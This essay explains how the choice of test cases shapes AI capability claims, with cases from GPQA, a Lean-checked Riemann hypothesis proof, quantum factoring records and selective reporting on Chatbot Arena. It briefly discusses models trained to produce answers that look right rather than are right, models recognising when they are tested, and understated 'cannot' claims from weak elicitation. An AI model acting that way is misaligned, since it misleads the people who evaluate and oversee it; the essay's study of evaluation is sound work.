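# Who chooses the test cases when an AI's claimed capability or knowledge is checked

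## What is being checked, and who can choose the tests?

When a company announces that its AI system can write software or pass a medical exam, the evidence is almost always a set of test cases. A test case is a question or task for the system, together with a way to score the answer. Nobody can test a system on every question it might be given, so somebody has to choose some of them, and the same score can mean very different things depending on who chose. Statisticians treat this as a sampling problem, while cryptographers and complexity theorists treat it as the problem of checking a party that may lie, and researchers who test AI now draw on both approaches.

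In cryptography, the prover is the party that makes a claim and gains if others believe it, and the verifier checks the claim without trusting the prover. With AI, the prover is usually the model's maker. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) takes the model's owner as the typical case, since the owner may need a favourable audit before it can deploy the model or sell access to it. The model itself can also be the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract, which a human then has to judge without time to read every passage closely. Even if the model doesn't want anything, training that rewards the contracts the human accepts will favour contracts that look right, whether or not they are.

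A maker may also gain from being believed when it claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous, because that claim clears the way for a release. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, outside tests sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests do. A prover making a "cannot" claim has an incentive to pick tests the model will fail, rather than tests it will pass.

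### Turning "it knows chemistry" into a claim

No verifier can check the claim "it knows chemistry" until someone specifies which questions count as chemistry, how many the model must get right, and who marks the answers. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template with four blanks: an amount, of a concept, in some instances, from a population. For chemistry, that might mean measuring the amount of chemical knowledge, as the share of correct answers, in a model's replies to questions from ten years of one university's final exams. The domain of the claim is the population, including how often each kind of question appears in it.

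Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, define a capability in nearly the same way, as a probability distribution over questions and acceptable answers. They add that a claim to have the capability means little until somebody specifies the evaluator. In their analogy, a coin toss is random enough against an opponent relying on eyesight, but not against one with sensors and a computer that can predict how the coin will land. Likewise, a model that looks competent to a casual questioner may look poor to a better-equipped one.

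Once the domain is fixed, the chemistry claim can take three forms. An existence claim is that the model can solve at least one case of some kind, such as an open problem in synthesis. A rate claim is that the model gets a certain share of cases right, such as 90% of the exam questions. A universal claim is that the model gets every case in the domain right, for example that it never calls a dangerous mixture of household cleaners safe.

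Existence, universal and rate claims require different evidence. One genuine success proves an existence claim, and failures refute it only if the tester has tried every case in the domain. One failure refutes a universal claim, while successes prove it only if they cover the whole domain. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related point that universal claims do not survive much widening of the domain, because adding a single adversarially chosen task lowers the worst-case score to the score on that task. No single result settles a rate claim, which depends on the number of cases attempted. If a press release mentions only twelve right answers, readers can't tell whether there were 12 attempts or 1,200.

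Makers publish rate claims on benchmarks more often than any other kind of claim. Couteau and colleagues write the rate as E[f(X)], the average value of f(X), where X is a case drawn from the domain at its natural frequency and f(X) is 1 if the model's answer passes the scoring rule and 0 if it fails. Accuracy is one such average, and the share of harmful answers is another, with a different scoring rule. Common measures of fairness between groups compare a few of these averages.

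*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a slightly different split, in which a capability may be absent, partially present or robustly present. These categories correspond roughly to universal, existence and rate claims. "Absent" denies an existence claim, so it is a universal claim about failure and is hard to establish. "Partially present" requires little more than an existence claim, while "robustly present" requires at least a high success rate.

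Problems usually arise when people use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with models that recognise when they are being tested, accepts that an existence claim holds for the conditions in which the tester saw the success. The test alone does not justify a claim about how often the model will do the same thing after release.

### A real case: 448 questions and "graduate-level reasoning"

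A claim can also be broader than the domain its test cases cover. In December 2025, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel went through the launch table for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025). One row was labeled "graduate-level reasoning" and gave a score of 87%, and she said other developers use the label in the same way. The score came from GPQA, a benchmark (a published set of test cases) of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Reuel, experts built GPQA for research on how people can supervise AI systems.

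*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), had already worked through this example. It suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Experts with PhDs get only about 65% on GPQA, and the guide accepts, for the most part, that a high score shows a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is more doubtful about the claim that a model can answer "graduate-level questions across scientific fields", since GPQA has no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions. For general reasoning, it finds the evidence largely missing and suggests looking for, among other things, results on logic puzzles or philosophical arguments and a correlation with real graduate exams.

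*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the guide, explains this by distinguishing a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook), from a construct, which nobody can measure directly (reasoning, intelligence). The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that even reading a plain benchmark score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means. That seems right, though a rate claim about a fixed list of questions is nearly an exception, because so little is being claimed.

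A high GPQA score is some evidence that a model knows chemistry, but weaker evidence than the overall number suggests. For *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, ran 22 models on a version of GPQA and estimated the difficulty of each question. The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a score averaged over three sciences will tend to overstate how well a model knows chemistry.

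Outside experts wrote the questions, but the maker chose to feature this benchmark rather than another and to put the words "graduate-level reasoning" beside it. So even though the questions were honest, the maker still chose the claim that the score appeared to support.

### Who can do the choosing

Any of three parties can choose the test cases, or the cases can be drawn at random. One of these parties is the prover, which usually knows the model best and has the most to gain from choosing favorable cases.

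The verifier can choose the tests instead, which removes that motive, but it may know little about where the model is weak. It can also have someone else supply the material. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, for example, outside data providers submit original datasets and the agency tests models on them in a closed environment, so that the data cannot leak into training. Its first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

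Test cases can be chosen at random, by a lottery or a random number generator. Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving the draw from a public value that nobody can steer, such as a lottery result announced after the prover has fixed its model. An independent test is a test case that the prover neither chose nor could predict before fixing its model and its claim, so a random draw published too early would not supply any. A person still has to write the list that the cases are drawn from.

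Finally, the tests can be chosen by a rival with an interest in exposing failure, such as a competing company or a sceptical academic. *Foundational Challenges* describes disputes over capabilities as informally following this pattern, with one group reporting a success and another showing a surprising failure. The rival can also be a second AI. Chen and colleagues describe debate, a proposed safety method in which two opposed models argue before a weaker human judge. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) formalise the idea mathematically in *Refereed Learning*. Their setup has a verifier, who must pick the better of two models, and two competing provers, who can be imagined as each promoting a different model. A rival may know things the verifier doesn't, but its choice of tests deserves as much suspicion as the prover's, because it benefits if the claim is disbelieved.

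### Twenty tests on a list of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a maker publishes a list of 1,000 tasks and claims that its model can do 90% of them, when in fact it always succeeds at 600 and always fails at the other 400. Only 20 tests can be run. Limits like this can arise because some tests are expensive. Canetti and colleagues mention models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction can mean synthesising and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope.

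If the prover picks the 20 tasks, it takes them from the 600 the model can do, and the model passes all 20. A hostile verifier who knows the model's weak spots takes them from the 400 it can't do, and the model fails all 20. A random draw gives about 12 passes, since 60% of 20 is 12. By comparison, a second model, for which the claim is true, can do 900 of the tasks.

| Who picks the 20 tasks | Passes if the model can do 600 | Passes if the model can do 900 |
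|---|---|---|
| The prover | 20 | 20 |
| A hostile verifier, or a rival, who knows the weak spots | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | about 12 | about 18 |

Only the random draw separates the two models, because a rival could pick from the good model's 100 failures and the poor model's maker could pick from its 600 successes. Twenty passes picked by the prover show only that the model can do at least 20 of the 1,000 tasks, or 2%. Twenty failures picked by a rival show only that it can do at most 980. Neither bound helps much in judging a claim of 90%, though a single failure would disprove a claim of 100%. A verifier who picks by hunch will get a score somewhere between 0 and 20 and can't know how far the hunch has shifted it.

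Two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover, describe the problem. Completeness is the chance that a check accepts a true claim. Soundness error is the chance that it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) explains the underlying idea: an honest prover should usually be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest one should usually fail to convince it of a false one. When the prover picks the 20 tasks, completeness and soundness error are both 100%. The hostile selection reduces both to zero, because the check now rejects everybody. A useful check needs high completeness and low soundness error. How close a random draw comes to this depends on the pass mark and the number of tests.

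A check with 20 tests cannot distinguish a model that can do 900 of 1,000 tasks from one that can do 899, even though a claim of 90% is false for the second. Couteau and colleagues build this limit into their definitions. Their verifier should accept a claim that is close enough to the truth and reject one that is far enough off, with no guarantee for claims in between.

### The choices behind the list

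Even a fair draw can only pick tasks from the list, and in the example the prover, the model's maker, wrote the list. If the maker left off awkward tasks, the draw cannot test them. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score over the wider universe of similar questions. The draw of 20 estimates benchmark accuracy. How often customers ask for each task also matters. Suppose the 600 tasks that the model can do make up 90% of customers' requests. Then the maker's claim is false about the list but true about the requests, and the dispute is about which of the two is the domain.

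Someone also chooses the scoring rule, and the two sides may apply it differently, particularly where human judges decide whether an answer is harmful or helpful. Couteau and colleagues calculate that if the prover's judges and the verifier's judges disagree on 5% of the domain, their two rates can differ by up to five percentage points, so one side may report 90% and the other 85% without either cheating.

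Someone also has to choose the test setup, which consists of the wording of the instructions, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability includes consistency, which is whether a model does the same thing when it repeats a task. Average accuracy doesn't measure this consistency. Suppose one model always succeeds at 600 of 1,000 tasks and always fails the other 400, while a second model succeeds at each task in 60% of runs. Both average 60%, but on the paper's measure of consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, the first model scores 1 and the second 0.04. If the maker allows five independent attempts at each task and counts the best, the second model's score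 rises to about 99%, while the first model's stays at 60%.

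## What does a single success prove if the prover picked the problem?

Twenty passes on tasks the maker chose were almost no evidence of a 90% success rate, but any one of them would have proved that the model can do at least one task on the list. That proof holds even if the maker searched for a task that would work.

Most important existence claims are bolder, such as "our model can solve a really hard problem". A success supports such a claim only if a verifier who doesn't trust the prover can check the answer. There must also be evidence that the problem was hard, and that evidence must predate the success and come from someone other than the prover.

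### A problem from 1859

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets both conditions about as well as anything could. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. The zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) carry information about how often prime numbers occur, and the hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the most classical and compelling of the problems for which the institute offered $1 million prizes in 2000. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

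Alpöge chose this problem, so in a sense the prover picked the test. But he picked it from a very short list that other people had written, and Anthropic had no influence over how hard it was. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky wrote that with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

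Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, instead of a conventional paper. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking?

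A dishonest prover would probably try to cheat on the third question, for instance by quietly redefining the zeta function so that the theorem becomes trivial. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out by supplying the statement of the hypothesis themselves. They took it from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it, and put it in a separate file that used nothing of Alpöge's. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem was exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the library too, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official copies byte for byte.

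On the kernel question, several checkers written by different programmers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have a formal guarantee that no false proof can get past them, as long as set theory itself is sound. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on his university's servers, where one independent checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He also confirmed a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff posted on 25 November.

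Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects human understanding to be hard to reach, and its prize rules consider understanding as well as correctness. That is a serious matter for mathematics, but it doesn't affect whether the problem has been solved. Some successes take far less work to check. In July 2026 an AI model resolved a problem from 1939 on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified the result by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

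### What the proof leaves open

The proof establishes that Claude, working with an expert, can solve at least one problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. The claim has to mention the expert because, in the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering the work to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A Lean file can't show how to divide the credit between them, so a claim about Claude alone would need a demonstration without Alpöge.

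The proof also gives no success rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts were made. At least one earlier attempt failed. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes asking an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas and none worked. On a second try, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model with separate jobs. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That valuable result gave Anthropic a reason to publish the failure, and attempts that produced nothing are less likely to be published.

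The cost is unknown as well. *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power he used, and argues that this is central to what an individual could hope to do with the same tools. The August attempt used 31 million output tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes), but it was a different run and it failed. The timeline in Alpöge's letter, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, dates the main advances but does not give the cost. We also can't simply pool his proof with OpenAI's October release of several hundred results to get an overall rate, since most of those came from a single prompt.

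A single proof, however hard the theorem, can't show that an AI's ability extends to other fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

### Numbers that are easy to factor

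The difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis was public knowledge. But a problem constructed by the prover can look hard and have a shortcut that only the prover knows. The records for factoring numbers on quantum computers illustrate this.

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. This seems to be very slow on ordinary computers when the number is large and the primes are random, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on that. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer factor quickly. Setting a record for the largest number factored has therefore become a natural way to advertise progress in quantum computing.

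Shor's algorithm starts by picking a base, a whole number smaller than the number to be factored. The quantum computer then finds how many steps it takes for the remainders to repeat when successive powers of the base are divided by the number to be factored. For 143 with the base 12, the period is two, because 12 squared is 144, one more than 143, so the remainders alternate between 12 and 1. The last step is ordinary arithmetic. The largest number that divides both 143 and 12 − 1 is 11, and the largest that divides both 143 and 12 + 1 is 13, which gives the two factors of 143.

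With a period of two, there is almost nothing for the quantum computer to do. Any product of two different odd primes has exactly two bases that have this period and reveal the factors (for 143 they are 12 and 131). For a number with hundreds of digits, the chance of picking one at random is negligible, but someone who already knows the factors can calculate one immediately. Earlier experiments had relied on simplifications that depended on knowing the answer. In *Oversimplifying quantum factoring*, Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013) showed that with the right base, the quantum part of the algorithm is equivalent to flipping a coin, and they "factored" a 20,000-bit number that way. The size of the number is therefore very little evidence of how good the machine is. They argued that a valid experiment must not use the answer it is meant to find.

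A demonstration can also be weak because the chosen number is easy to factor. In 2018 Dash and colleagues reported factoring 4,088,459 on an IBM quantum processor, by their account the largest number factored on a quantum device at the time. Anyone can factor it with a pocket calculator. Its square root is just under 2,022, and 2,022² is 4,088,484, which is 25 too big. The number is therefore 2,022² − 5², which factors into (2,022 − 5) × (2,022 + 5), or 2,017 × 2,027. This method is quick here because the two primes are so close together, which large random primes practically never are.

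Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) mocked quantum factoring records in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*. The home computer dated from 1981, and the dog found a factor of both 15 and 21 by barking three times. The paper also proposes serious rules, which would in effect take the choice of number away from the people who want the record. The numbers should be products of randomly generated primes, large enough not to be trivial. The experimenters should not know the factors beforehand, and nobody should use an ordinary computer to shrink the problem before the quantum machine starts.

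The answers in these records were correct, as anyone can check by multiplying the factors. Each experiment proves that this device, with this preparation, produced the factors of this number, but it doesn't follow that the device can factor numbers of this size.

### A signature from 2009

On 2 May 2016 Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of bitcoin. He published a blog post that appeared to show him signing a text by Jean-Paul Sartre with one of Nakamoto's keys.

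A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits that exact message. The signature in Wright's post did pass a check against one of Nakamoto's keys. But readers soon found that Nakamoto had made it to sign a 2009 bitcoin transaction, not the Sartre text, and that it had been public for seven years, so anyone could have copied it.

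A valid signature from Wright on a new sentence written by a sceptic would have shown that he could use the key. A signature fits only one message, and nobody could have signed that sentence in 2009, so there would have been no old signature to copy. It would not have proved that he invented bitcoin, because people can share or steal keys. Cryptographers have built protocols called proofs of knowledge on challenges like this.

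Wright did once let somebody else choose the message, in a private session before the announcement. Gavin Andresen, an early bitcoin developer, picked a sentence, watched the check succeed and was convinced. However, the check ran on a laptop that Wright's side had supplied, and Andresen couldn't take the signature away. He later testified that somebody could have fooled him by swapping the software. In 2024 the High Court in London ruled that Wright was not Nakamoto. A verifier gains little from picking the problem if the prover controls the check, which is one reason it matters that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own machines.

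### Who picks the message

Cryptographers had worked out long before how much the choice of message matters. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, ranked forgeries by what the forger can get signed:

| Forgery | What the forger can do | Who picks the message |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | Sign at least one new message, possibly gibberish | Nobody; the forger takes whatever comes out |
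| Selective | Sign one particular message | The forger, before starting the attack |
| Universal | Sign any message at all | Anybody |

Wright's signature does not qualify as even the lowest rank of forgery, because a forgery must be on a message the owner has not already signed.

Existential forgery can be easy. In the simplest form of RSA signatures, a signature is valid if raising it to a public power and dividing by a public number leaves the message as the remainder. Suppose the power is 3 and the number is 33 (real ones have hundreds of digits). A forger without the private key picks the signature first, say 5. The cube of 5 is 125, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33, so 5 is a valid signature on the message "26". To sign a message chosen in advance, such as "27", the forger would have to work the calculation backwards, which is hard at realistic sizes. Practical systems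 prevent this forgery by scrambling the message before signing it.

Success on a problem the prover chose can be misleading evidence, because the prover may have picked the answer first and then found a question to fit it. For example, someone could multiply 2,017 by 2,027 and then announce the factors of 4,088,459. Designers of signature schemes worry about existential forgeries, the weakest kind of success, because they want to rule out every kind. Someone judging a demonstration of ability should look for the strongest kind, in which the prover succeeds on whatever problems others choose. A proof of a conjecture from 1859 falls between the two, since the problem was at least fixed long before the work began.

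### Why a missing demonstration proves less

Successes on problems the prover chose establish a minimum for a model's ability, but not a maximum. The absence of a success doesn't establish a maximum either, because the model may have failed for lack of ability or because nobody has yet asked it in the right way or run enough attempts.

The months before the Riemann proof show how little such an absence can prove. After Claude's failed attempt in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. According to TechSpot, the mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from the approaches behind that work to the hypothesis. Anthropic didn't expect one either. They may all have been right about those techniques, but anyone who concluded that AI couldn't prove the hypothesis was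 proved wrong within about three months. The Claude of November may also have been a stronger model than the one that failed, in which case the August failure was a poor guide to what the later model could do.

Even with one model, the result can depend on effort. In August the first 650 ideas led nowhere. The advance on the zeros came only after Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told the model to try again and kept sending it messages like "keep going". If he had stopped after the first session, the model would not have demonstrated an ability it evidently had. This is a particular problem when a maker claims that its model cannot do something dangerous, because the failure could come from a half-hearted attempt rather than a real inability.

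A missing demonstration is some evidence against a claim when giving one would be easy and the prover has every reason to do it. The holder of Nakamoto's key could sign a stranger's sentence in seconds, and doing so in 2016 would have ended the argument in Wright's favour. He published an old signature instead, which was fairly strong evidence that he couldn't produce a new one. The lack of a demonstration didn't support the same conclusion about AI and the Riemann hypothesis in October, because giving one would have meant solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

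### A short test for a demonstration

Four questions catch most of the trouble:

1. Did somebody other than the prover set the problem, before the attempt began?
2. Was there independent evidence that it was hard, such as a record of failures by capable people?
3. Can a verifier who distrusts the prover check the answer, using its own copy of the problem and its own equipment?
4. Could the solution have been planted, whether by building the problem from its answer, by copying an old answer, or by training the model on one?

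The last question is worth asking even about the Riemann proof, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written 940 pages towards a proof without AI and, according to Williams, had shared them with other mathematicians months before. His draft is an unlikely source, however. Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready by Masullo's own account, and Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release.

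Anthropic's August result is a less clear case. Nobody had asked Claude to raise the 41.6% bound. It found the improvement while attempting something else, and Anthropic decided to announce it, so the answer to the first question is no. But mathematicians had spent decades raising that bound, which is good evidence that improving it was hard. The proof also has a Lean version that passed the standard comparison tool, and two outside experts examined the paper. The main worry about planting is that the result was already in the literature. Claude's subagents searched 54 papers and didn't find it, but this was Claude checking its own work. The result stands as an existence claim because its difficulty doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The answer to the first question is also no for the factoring of 4,088,459, and the answer to the second weakens that case further.

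## How much does reporting only the best results inflate a score?

If a maker tries its model on a hundred problems and publishes only the one it solved, that result still shows the model can solve at least one. But reporting only the best of several scores distorts a claim about how often the model succeeds, because readers take that score as typical. This can happen even when every published number is accurate and an honest outsider wrote all the questions.

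A maker can select favorable results in many ways. It can generate several answers to each question and keep the best, or repeat the test and report the best run. It can train several variants of a model and publish the highest score among them. It can report only some benchmarks, or only part of one. It can choose the prompts, the number of worked examples and the testing software after seeing which combination scores highest. Most announcements also compare models, so a maker can choose a weak or outdated rival as the baseline, or put less effort into getting good answers out of it. Some of this is ordinary product development. A company that tries ten variants should release the best one, but the score that got it chosen is a poor estimate of how good it is.

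Mild forms of selective reporting appear in ordinary press releases. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) examined several. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, with a prompt that made it reason step by step. The other models' scores came from tests without that prompt, where GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3. Anthropic had compared its largest Claude 3 model with OpenAI's year-old figures for GPT-4, although a newer version of GPT-4 beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both.

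Selection can also push a result down, which matters for claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological weapons and reported no significant effect. It split the task into five stages and treated them as five unrelated hypotheses, which makes it harder for any result to count as statistically significant. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together gives a significant effect.

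### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a maker trains ten equally good variants and tests each one once. Each score is the true ability plus luck. The luck is independent between variants and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.

If a single score has probability p of falling below some level, all ten scores fall below it with probability p¹⁰, which equals 0.5 when p = 0.933. On a normal curve, 93.3% of scores fall below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the median best-of-ten score is about 1.5s too high. The average error is slightly larger, at 1.54s.

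Reporting only the best results adds more points on a short test than on a long one, because scores on a short test vary more by chance. If a model's true success rate is 60%, the standard deviation of its score is 4.9 percentage points on 100 randomly drawn questions (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) and 1.5 points on 1,000.

| Equal variants tested | Average inflation, in standard deviations | Points added, 100 questions | Points added, 1,000 questions |
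|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.3 | 3.9 |

The first few extra attempts cause most of the inflation, and going from 10 variants to 100 adds less than one more standard deviation. The table assumes that each variant gets its own random questions. If all the variants answer the same questions, their chance errors partly overlap, and the inflation is smaller.

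Drawing tasks at random doesn't prevent an inflated score if the prover can keep redrawing and report only the best result. In the earlier example, a model that can do 600 of 1,000 listed tasks passes about 12 of 20 random ones. If its maker takes ten separate draws of 20 and reports the best, the reported score is about 15 of 20.

Real variants differ in ability, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. If the variants' true abilities have a standard deviation t, their scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), which is the number to multiply by the figures in the second column. On average, a share s²/(t² + s²) of the winner's lead is luck and will disappear on a retest, while the rest reflects a real difference in ability. Most of the argument about AI's best-known leaderboard depends on how large t is.

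### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Users write the questions, so the models' makers can't choose the test cases.

However, makers could choose which results to show. In March 2024 the operators, then called LMSYS (2024), published a policy that let makers test unreleased models under code names. The operators reported the rating privately, and testing continued until the rating settled or the maker withdrew the model. A maker can't hide the score of a model it releases, according to LMArena, but it can drop a variant without anyone else seeing its score.

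Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how makers used this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper acknowledges that many of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 of the site's head-to-head contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The answers, which may sometimes be wrong, suggest that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. By the same method, the researchers found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and none from academic labs.

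To estimate how much a maker could gain by reporting only its best result, the paper simulated a family of variants averaging 1,200 points. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. Voting luck alone can't produce either number. The appendix calculates that after 3,000 votes the luck in a score has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the best of 10 identical variants would gain about 10 points. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65, and gaining 50 from 20 would require about 27.

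In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The exact answer is about 14. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck adds to the score, but disagree about how much the variants differ.

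In an example in the paper's appendix, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points would be real, meaning that voters would keep preferring that variant, and about four would be luck. This supports LMArena's argument that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help makers find their best model. But the comparison between makers would still be unfair, because a rival with an equally good set of variants that submitted only one, picked without this information, would on average score more than 40 points lower. And "better" here means better at winning votes on this site, which may not carry over to other uses.

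The researchers also tried the method on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a maker exploits this noise by submitting twice and reporting the better score. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to noise, since it is about twice its standard error. But it comes from a single pair, and the paper describes the two scores as the extremes of what the versions obtained, so a typical gap may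 be smaller.

The paper's complaints went beyond private testing. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which can help a company learn what scores well on the test. The operators had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to users, mostly without announcing it, so newer models were rarely compared with them.

### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

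Nobody outside Meta and the site's operators knows how the 27 variants scored, so Singh and colleagues can't say how much Meta gained from testing so many. In April 2025 it became public that the Llama 4 model behind Meta's high place on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. The operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests and added the released model to the site.

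*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model that a customer could download had achieved all the published scores. This is more misleading than picking one lucky variant, because retesting that variant would at least show how good it is.

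The two sides also dispute whether the leaderboard's policy was secret. The 2024 policy described private testing and withdrawal, but it was evidently unclear about whether makers could test several variants, because LMArena promised in its reply to say so explicitly. LMArena also pointed out that any maker could do this if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January.

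Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* (last updated on 30 April 2026), still lets makers test several variants in private. Arena marks a score from before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The maker must also keep the launched model's API (the connection through which other software uses it) open for at least 30 days, or Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

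New votes reduce the effect of luck because the maker didn't use them to pick a variant, but it takes many to outweigh the old ones. In 2025 LMArena planned to ask for 2,000 new votes. If 2,000 new votes are averaged with 3,000 old ones, about three-fifths of the luck remains. New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ.

### Are scores higher on the benchmarks that makers publicise?

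If makers tune their models to certain benchmarks and publish the results, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for such a gap and found only a small one.

The method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability number, each benchmark gets a difficulty number, and the expected score rises with the difference between them. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

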